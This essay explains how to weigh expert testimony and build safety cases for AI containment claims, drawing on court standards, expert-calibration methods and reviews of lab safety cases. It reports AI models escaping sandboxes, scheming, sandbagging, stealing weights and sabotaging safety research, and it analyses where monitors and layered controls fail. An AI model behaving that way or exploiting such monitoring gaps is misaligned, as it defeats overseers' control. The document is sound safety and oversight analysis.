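The U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) made trial judges responsible for deciding whether an expert's reasoning is reliable enough for a jury to hear. A judge can consider whether the theory or technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant scientists widely accept it. The National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) notes that judges don't have to use these criteria and can consider others.

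The engineer's opinion about the firewall would do reasonably well on some of these factors, because other people can attack the firewall and her colleagues can review her method. But hardly anybody knows the error rate, meaning how often people who call a sandbox secure turn out to be wrong. A company that has planted flaws for its testers to find can at least estimate how often the testers' method misses one.

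Under *Daubert*, judges were to focus on an expert's methods, not her conclusions. *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) showed that the two are hard to separate. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, chemicals he was exposed to at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that developed a different kind of tumour after being injected with large doses of PCBs. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this testimony. It held that a judge doesn't have to accept an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word, and may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. An expert who concluded from 300 clean sessions that "checkpoint 12 cannot escape" would leave a similar gap.

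*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony from scientists to engineers and other technical experts, who would make up most of the witnesses on containment. An expert had examined a blown-out minivan tyre by eye and hand and concluded that a defect caused the blowout. The Supreme Court accepted that this kind of inspection may be reasonable in general, but asked whether the expert's method could show why this particular tyre had failed, since it was old, badly worn and had poorly repaired punctures. The Court also expected experts to be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work. By that standard, a security engineer who would want two weeks inside a bank's network before vouching for it should not vouch for an AI company's cluster after an afternoon.

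Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements. In the text that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces reproduces, in force since December 1, 2023, the side calling an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
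- the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the facts of the case.

The 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 added the burden of proof to the rule's text. It also changed the last requirement, which used to be that the expert had applied the methods reliably and is now that the opinion itself reflects a reliable application of them. A court can therefore exclude the opinion of an expert who used a good method but claimed too much for the result.

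DLA Piper (2023) calls the amendment a clarification but expects substantial effects, because many federal courts had been misapplying the rule by letting juries decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis for her opinion. The judge should have decided this first. But the effects have limits. Proskauer cites *Vanzant v. Hill's Pet Nutrition*, a pet food case in which a judge considered the new wording shortly before it took effect and still admitted the disputed testimony.

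Overclaiming by forensic scientists was one of the concerns behind the amendment. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702: The Inside Story* recounts that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic testimony for the President's science advisers, asked the rules committee for standards to keep such testimony valid and not overstated. The note to the amendment warns forensic experts against claiming certainty when their method is subjective. The same restraint would suit a red team reporting that it found no way for an AI system to escape containment.

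The "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702 applies to whether the testimony is reliable enough to hear. An expert could meet it while testifying that the chance of a breach is 1%.

Courts may soon have to hear experts on these subjects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

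### Testimony about AI in general

In cases like Joiner's, lawyers distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease in people) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's disease). The claimant normally has to prove both.

Statistics about a population can help with the second question, but only up to a point. If exposed people get a disease at *R* times the rate of otherwise similar people who weren't exposed, the share of cases among the exposed that is due to the exposure is roughly

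(*R* − 1)/*R*.

With *R* = 3 the share is two thirds, and with *R* = 1.5 it is one third. Some courts therefore look for an *R* above 2, which makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused a typical case. But the claimant may not be typical, because he may have had a tiny dose or smoked for thirty years.

Most public testimony about containment is general. Webtekno reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. That may be right, but it would not help a reviewer judge whether checkpoint 12 will leave an offline cluster in the next four weeks. A reassuring statement that the industry has decades of experience with sandboxes would not help either. To connect either statement to the company's claim, an expert would have to name a specific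 escape route, explain why she thinks this cluster has it, and explain why checkpoint 12 could or could not find it.

This analogy fails in several places. A claimant must prove general causation to win, but a red team can refute the claim that nothing could get out of the cluster by getting out through an open port, without any theory of what AI systems can do. A lawsuit also concerns an injury that has already happened, whereas the company has no breach to explain and is asking about the future. Finally, an agent may look for weaknesses in its sandbox, which chemicals don't do in the body, so averages over many clusters are a worse guide than averages over many patients.

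Courts and containment reviews differ most in who has the burden of proof. A court usually makes the person who alleges harm prove it, so excluding a doubtful expert tends to help the defendant. In a containment review, a developer who wants approval for a run has to show that it is safe. A reviewer who ignored every warning that was less likely than not to be true could approve a run with a 40% chance of a breach, even if the company's limit is 1%. The reviewer should ask the courts' questions about reliability, but can give weak testimony less weight instead of excluding it.

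### Weighting experts by their accuracy

When experts disagree about a number, the company could take a simple average. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

Each expert answers questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The company might ask how many of 20 planted flaws an earlier team found, or how many days a vendor took to fix a particular virtual machine.

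The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*ᵢ and the shares that actually occur *s*ᵢ. The model measures the mismatch over *N* questions as

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by luck. It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation for the expert's errors.

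An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, because her ranges were so wide that they excluded hardly anything. The model therefore also gives an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. If *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the whole plausible scale that each range covers, the score for one question is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ).

An expert who answers 10, 20 and 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 scores 1.19 for precision, while one who answers 10, 40 and 70 scores 0.24. The model averages each expert's precision scores over the questions and multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score to get a weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, however precise they are.

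Suppose the company asks three experts 20 test questions each, then asks them for *d*, the chance that its red team would find a way out if one exists. The information scores and the estimates of *d* are invented, and the calibration cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight | Estimate of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 73% | 45% |
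| Ben | 3, 8, 6, 3 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 27% | 70% |
| Carl | 6, 4, 4, 6 | About 1 in a million | 2.4 | 0% | 95% |

Carl's answers are the most precise, but the truth fell outside his 90% range on 12 of the 20 questions, so the model gives his estimate no weight. If the team finds no way out of the cluster, the simple average of the three estimates (70%) leaves a 17% chance that one exists. The weighted average (52%) leaves a 24% chance, and Carl's estimate alone would leave 3%.

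Researchers have disagreed about how much performance weighting helps. In 2008, Robert Clemen tested the method on questions not used to set the weights and found no significant advantage over equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 later studies, setting the weights on 80% of the test questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and information. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

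That last result matters for a containment claim, where a range that is too narrow can be more dangerous than one that is too wide. The method also works only if the test questions require the same skill as the real question. An expert who is good at predicting how quickly vendors fix flaws may be no better than Carl at judging a red team. A cautious company would calculate the result both ways and make sure its argument holds at 24% as well as 17%.

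### How accurate AI experts have been

Most of what is known about AI experts' accuracy comes from forecasts of how fast AI will improve. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), and it later compared their forecasts with what happened. On four questions about AI benchmarks, the experts had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. One of those outcomes was an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

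Experts do not seem to have fully corrected for their past underestimates of AI progress. FRI reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

If an expert says that no model will be able to exploit a certain weakness for at least two years, the record of expert forecasts and AISI's surprise at how soon models solved Zero Energy both suggest that the company should plan for less time.

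The record of benchmark forecasts is otherwise only indirect evidence about who can judge containment. A benchmark forecast predicts the best score that any model will get, while a containment claim is about whether one cluster has a weakness and whether one model will use it. Most of that depends on settings that benchmark forecasters never see. Someone who badly underestimated the Mathematical Olympiad result might still be excellent at spotting a misconfigured firewall.

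The company could start to build a more relevant record by asking its experts for a probability before each red-team exercise. It could then grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (lower is better). Suppose an engineer gives each of ten clusters a 20% chance that the team will find a way out, and the team finds a way out of four. Her score is 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.28. Someone who knew nothing about the individual clusters and said 40% every time would have scored 0.24. Ten cases are too few to dismiss the engineer's judgment, but enough that the company shouldn't assume her 20% is better than the average for similar clusters.

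### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Access and payment became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16. Their own announcements and OpenAI's describe quite different arrangements.

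| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
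| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

These assessments mostly cover what models try to do and whether anyone would notice. A reviewer could therefore learn a good deal from them about whether a system will try to escape or would be caught, but much less about whether it can get through a perimeter. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

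The access also falls short of an employee's, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks the conversations matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

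Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, a lack of warnings from staff is now weaker evidence that there is nothing to warn about.

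Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. If the company in the running example imposed that rule, the public would learn nothing about checkpoint 12, which is an internal model. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Reporting refusals is especially helpful because readers can then distinguish problems the assessors looked for and didn't find from problems they couldn't look for.

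Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits as essential, and Apollo soon used it. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the access OpenAI had first intended to give, and that talks were continuing on December 5. Nightingale considered the access too limited to assess the claims Apollo had set out to examine, a view that EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports.

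Anthropic's arrangements raise sharper concerns about evaluators' financial independence. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

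Control over the final report matters at least as much as payment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes people familiar with the talks as saying that in early October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Readers can rely more on a report that finds no problem if its evaluators are free to say when a company blocks or heavily redacts their work.

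### Two public statements

When asked in December about Apollo's complaint, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "leaned into safety and walked the walk on it". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, said in September that it was "very difficult" to make sure that test results are very informative about a model outside the test settings.

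| Question | Friar | Mallen |
|---|---|---|
| Access to this system | She is an insider, but mentions nothing she examined | He is not speaking about one system |
| Right field | Finance | Risks from loss of control of AI, which is relevant to tests but not specifically to network security |
| Track record | Cites no earlier judgements about containment | Cites none either, but OpenAI found failures in internal use that its tests had missed |
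| Who pays | OpenAI, whose conduct she was defending | A non-profit that evaluates AI safety, so he is playing down the value of his own kind of work |
| Can others check it | Only in part: OpenAI did pause training and invite assessors | Yes, by comparing test results with later behaviour |

Friar's statement is an opinion about her employer's conduct and gives a containment claim almost no support. The pauses and assessments themselves are better evidence of effort than her description of them, but effort doesn't show that a boundary works. A model reached the internet in September, when OpenAI had been strengthening its defences for weeks.

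Mallen's statement deserves more weight, though it is general and can't settle a specific claim. It gives the company's reviewer a reason to ask how closely the 300 test sessions resemble the 10,000 in the run. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford quoted in the same article, says that results vary more as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a whole system, and then several agents working together. Her warning applies to the company's test because its agents share a package store.

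## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The company now has a test of 300 sessions, a report from its red team, the records of earlier checkpoints and the opinions of several experts. None of these alone establishes the company's 1% claim. A safety case has to combine them into an argument that a sceptical reader can follow and challenge.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a structure called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "no agent can send data through the perimeter". Evidence is an observation or measurement, such as a log of the firewall's rules. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would be that all outgoing traffic passes through this firewall and that the rules in the log stayed in force for the whole run. The writer splits a large claim into smaller ones until there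 is evidence for each.

It is easy to leave the argument out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This omission matters because the evidence can be accurate while the claim is false. For example, the log of a company's firewall rules will still be correct if somebody has run a second cable around the firewall.

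The possible second cable is a defeater, a reason that would break a step of the case if it were true. The company can rule it out by inspecting the cluster, make it harmless by moving the cluster to a room with no outside line, or accept it as a residual doubt. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that a safety-critical case may keep such doubts only if somebody has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it.

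A one-page case for the company could start from the claim that, if checkpoint 12 runs 10,000 sessions in the offline cluster over four weeks with its present tools and settings, the chance that any agent exchanges data with an outside machine is less than 1%. The table lists the smaller claims this one depends on.

| Smaller claim | Argument and evidence | Defeater | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installed boundary matches the design and stays that way | An engineer from another team inspected it, and daily logs will show the live settings | Somebody changes a setting between checks | Accepted, at 0.2 percentage points |
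| The boundary has no usable way out | A red team with a 70% chance of finding one found none | The team missed it | Open, at 17% |
| Checkpoint 12 will not find and use a way out that the red team missed | No agent got out in 300 sessions drawn from the real work queue | Agents in the run get stuck in ways that the test never reached | Open, with no figure |
| The monitors would have recorded a breach in the test | They caught all 20 staged breaches | A kind of breach that nobody staged | Partly answered |
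| Sessions do not help one another | Agents can only read from the package store, and engineers reset it after every session | Signals through the store's speed | Open until somebody measures them |
| The case stays valid for four weeks | The model is frozen, and the run stops if anyone reports a serious flaw in the virtual machine | Nobody reads the report in time | Open until one person has the job |

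The case fails because the company doesn't have enough evidence that checkpoint 12 is unlikely to use a way out. Given the results of the red team's search, the chance that an agent uses a way out, if one exists, has to be below 4.8%. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior beliefs would need about 200,000 clean sessions to conclude that it is, and the company has 300.

The smaller claims also depend on one another. If the monitors can't detect some kind of breach, the 300 clean sessions are no evidence that it didn't happen. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI has a similar dependence. According to thezvi, Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that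 reasoning were undetectable, a lack of recorded attempts would be very weak evidence that there had been none.

### The weakest necessary support

Singh and colleagues grade a claim no higher than its weakest necessary support. The software agents in their mock-up got the lowest grade for safety on real accounts because the evidence about permission controls was missing. Without it, thousands more successes in the mock-up would not have raised the grade.

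Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions that connect a test to a conclusion under six headings. For the company, they come to this:

- fidelity: the test cluster works like the real one
- coverage: the test included the situations that matter
- observability: the monitors could detect a breach
- containment: the test itself could do only limited harm
- transfer: the results carry over from the test to the run
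- governance: the right people will review the record and use it in their decision.

Suppose a reviewer scores these out of ten as 9, 3, 8, 9, 5 and 9. The average is about 7, but under the rule the claim scores only 3. The rule also shows where further work would help. The lowest score is for coverage, so the company should run more sessions in which agents get stuck. A certificate for a better firewall would not raise the claim's score.

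A safety case is at most as strong as the weakest support its claim depends on, and it can be weaker. If a claim depends on six assumptions that each have an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. Support that the claim can do without does not set this limit. If an agent has to get through two boundaries to escape, either one is enough to stop it, so a weak outer boundary does not cancel out a strong inner one.

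### Two boundaries with shared causes of failure

Suppose the company builds a second boundary around the whole cluster. The red team attacks each boundary separately and finds nothing, which leaves each with a one-in-six chance of having a way through. Suppose also that the second boundary covers any later mistake in the settings of the first, so the company can use its whole 1% for undiscovered ways out.

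If the boundaries fail independently, the chance that both have a way through is

1/6 × 1/6 ≈ 2.8%.

Boundaries built by the same company rarely fail independently. Reliability engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, *β*, which is the share of failures that have a common cause. If each boundary has a probability *p* of failing, a common cause breaks both with probability *βp*, and separate causes break both with probability ((1 − *β*)*p*)². If a quarter of failures share a cause, the total is approximately

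(1/4 × 1/6) + (3/4 × 1/6)² ≈ 4.17% + 1.56% ≈ 5.7%.

The quarter is an invented figure, and the total is sensitive to it. A tenth would give 3.9%, and a half would give 9%. The company can at least look for the shared causes. The same engineers may have configured both boundaries, both may use the same make of firewall, or one administrator's password may open both. The red team could also be a shared cause of error, because if it overlooked a type of flaw in the inner boundary, it would probably overlook it in the outer one too. Singh and colleagues give an example from robotics, in which a software stop command waits in the same blocked queue as everything else and so provides no independent protection.

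Neither 2.8% nor 5.7% is low enough to support the 1% claim. The company could still support it by showing that an agent is unlikely to use a way out that exists. At 5.7%, the chance that an agent would use it must be below about 17%. Showing this would take about 47,000 clean sessions, far fewer than 200,000 but still far more than 300. Without such evidence, a cautious reviewer should assume that an agent will use any way out that exists.

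The company could narrow its claim, stating only that the chance of a breach is below 6%, and claim separately that a breach would do little harm. Someone would then have to agree that 6% is acceptable.

The company could also improve the boundary, but a third layer of the same kind would help very little. If the common causes broke all three layers, the total would fall only from 5.7% to 4.4%, because those causes account for 4.2%. Using a different supplier, a different team and separate passwords would reduce the 4.2% itself. If a quarter of failures still shared a cause, the chance of a way through each of two boundaries would have to fall from 17% to 3.7%, and the company would need a red team with a 94% chance of finding a way through. If the company can neither narrow the claim acceptably nor improve the boundary enough, it should not start the run.

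Monitoring is a different kind of layer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system also halts the output if Control Room itself goes down, so agents don't keep running when the stop is disabled. According to OpenAI, the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research job doesn't have to provide its own shutdown.

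The 35 seconds start only with the decision to intervene, whether human or automated. Business Today reported that in the September breach, a person began reviewing the alert up to 18 minutes after the model got out. An agent can exchange data with an outside machine in under a second, so the system is much better at limiting the harm from a breach than at preventing one.

Several stages of monitoring can also be mistaken for separate layers of protection. Help Net Security describes classifiers that check a model's activity at every token and flag suspicious activity for automated investigators. The investigators may greatly reduce false alarms, but they cannot catch what the classifiers miss because they examine only what the classifiers flag.

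### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind claims that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case with a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months.

Let *H* stand for severe harm through scheming, *S* for stealth at the level of the best humans, and *A* for basic situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind's argument runs:

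1. *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
2. The model lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause *H*.

The argument depends entirely on the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. If that is true, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. But if a model could do severe harm without exceptional stealth, its poor stealth scores would no longer be reassuring, and the case would depend on the tests of awareness alone.

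Barrett and colleagues looked for counter-examples to that premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, privileged access to an important system was enough to cause the damage without stealth, once the ordinary checks had failed.

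CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed. But Google DeepMind had argued that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and one good counterexample refutes that claim. The reviewers found little support for the claim in the original paper beyond a short analogy between AI systems and employees.

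The team then weighed the test results by asking whether each was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A failed red-team attack can be weighed in the same way. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks this ability in real use. The results for situational awareness were similar. Barrett and colleagues reported these judgements in words because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found it useful as a discipline but its results of little direct use.

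The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own evidence, that a safety case does not justify the decision it is meant to support. The reviewers brainstormed plausible alternatives to Google DeepMind's argument, chose the three most promising, and developed them in the CAE layout.

| Target of the counter-case | What it argues |
|---|---|
| The tests | Nobody had shown that the model was not underperforming on purpose, the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and it was unclear what tools and stored context the system would have in use |
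| Human oversight | AI systems act faster than employees and on a larger scale, many copies can fail in the same way, and people who review their work suffer from alert fatigue and trust automation too readily |
| Reliance on the product alone | Tests of a model at one moment cannot justify deployment without evidence about the developer's procedures and organisation, which aviation and nuclear power also require |

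The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" in the case meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also objected that the case did not say what behaviour would invalidate it. This omission matters because some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness also make a model more useful, so developers work to improve them.

It was also unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of their criticism may be too harsh for a research paper. They had little contact with the developer, and some of the analysis they found missing may exist unpublished. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the review method that the paper recommends. None of this affects the CrowdStrike example, which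 anyone can check.

A counter-case for the running example might claim that an agent will escape through the package store. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a similar service. To make the argument, the counter-case's author would have to find out which software the store runs, which flaws researchers have reported in it, who can change its contents, and what happens when it crashes. Someone assigned to argue this will probably examine the store more closely than someone asked to list general doubts about the cluster.

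### A case for a model already in use

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a 60-page report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calls it a risk report because "safety case" implies a rigour that Bowman thinks AI safety has not reached.

Anthropic had hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it would not intend any, and that people would notice and stop an attempt. These match the claims that a system cannot escape, will not try, or would be caught. None of the arguments was strong enough. Current models could already do a fair amount of harm if nobody monitored them. Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context made a model depart from its normal behaviour.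 Over a run as long as the company's, even rare failures are likely. No frontier developer had all the infrastructure for a compelling argument that it would catch an attempt.

Anthropic listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research. It defended a few dozen small claims about its models and safeguards, then used them to explain why the risk from each pathway was low. This layout can expose causes that several pathways share. For example, a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking turned out to be critical to two or three of them.

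Most of the work went into finding out who would see a strange action, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. It involved talking to hundreds of people and took about six months. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report. They disputed some details but agreed that the risk was very low. The report came too late to inform the release of Claude Opus 4, which people had already been using for months. The company in the running example can't spend six months on each checkpoint, so it would have to reuse most of its case and argue again only for what had changed. To do that, it would need a record of which claims depend on which settings.

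Feakins and colleagues object more generally to safety cases that begin at the end of development. In established industries, engineers start the case with the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. Safety engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision already made "paper safety". By this standard, the company should have opened its case when it first considered a shared package store, because leaving the store out would have been easy then.

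Feakins and colleagues also answer Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases are bad for developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but an author who needs approval has a reason to select favourable evidence, and Greenblatt's worry applies to any case that nobody is trying to defeat. Barrett and colleagues addressed this by trying to show that the system was unsafe.

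### The standards that developers set themselves

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 make safety documentation a condition of continuing frontier training. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the procedure. Another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

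Other provisions deal with defeaters that appear later. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to pause all affected runs. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

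The vetoes make it easier to stop a run, but the reviewers all read the same document and work for the same company, so a flaw that the document omits could easily escape all of them. Their combined chance of noticing a fatal flaw is therefore lower than if they were independent. Three independent reviewers, each with a 50% chance of noticing the flaw, would have an 87.5% chance that at least one did. The dissent report is an internal counter-case and should help with this if its author has enough time and access and doesn't fear for their career, though a colleague is still a weaker check than an outsider.

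The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI described four layers of safeguards that protect its models from training to release, so that if one fails, others remain. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Once employees begin using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and company code, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and monitoring. At each stage, it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A claim that a model is contained during training therefore doesn't automatically hold for internal use, because much of the original boundary is gone.

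Most of the September rules concern procedure. Singh and colleagues warn against treating a supervised procedure as technical validation, while one of the counter-cases against Google DeepMind is about the opposite mistake, relying on technical tests without evidence about procedure. The company needs technical evidence, such as a scan, to show that a port is closed, because three vetoes cannot show this. It also needs evidence about procedure to show who is allowed to open the port next week, which the scan does not show.

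OpenAI's rules are also more definite than those in most earlier published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

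Several of the gaps would weaken a containment claim. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Safeguards against loss of control were mostly plans for research. Many frameworks listed steps, such as pausing, that a company "may consider", and left unclear who could veto a decision. SaferAI also asks for affirmative evidence of safety, such as a safety case, where other measures aren't sufficient. Its "containment measures" have a narrower purpose than the containment the company claims, since they are information-security controls to stop people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out.

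The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. They also predate the incidents of 2026 and OpenAI's new rules. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos worked on both this rating and the review of Google DeepMind's case, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

### What the law requires

Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of legal rules that refer to these frameworks. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a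 violation.

The main evidence these provisions call for is an account of how a company manages risk. A developer could have an excellent framework and still run a cluster with an open port. The Californian fine may also give companies a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is harder to violate.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European rules. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released, and in some cases to internal models where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A run like the company's would at most fall into the internal group. According to ITPro, OpenAI also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is separate from these legal rules.

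### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the company's one-page case, nobody has a figure for the chance that checkpoint 12 would use a way out. Without that figure, the run can't go ahead if the company has to show that it is safe, but it can if a critic has to show that it is dangerous.

The burden that Buhl and colleagues place on developers applies to both developing and deploying a system. The strongest reasons for placing it on developers are that a developer knows its own system best and that other people would suffer much of the harm. OpenAI's leaders have accepted a version of this burden. In a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI recommends that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open how to enforce this.

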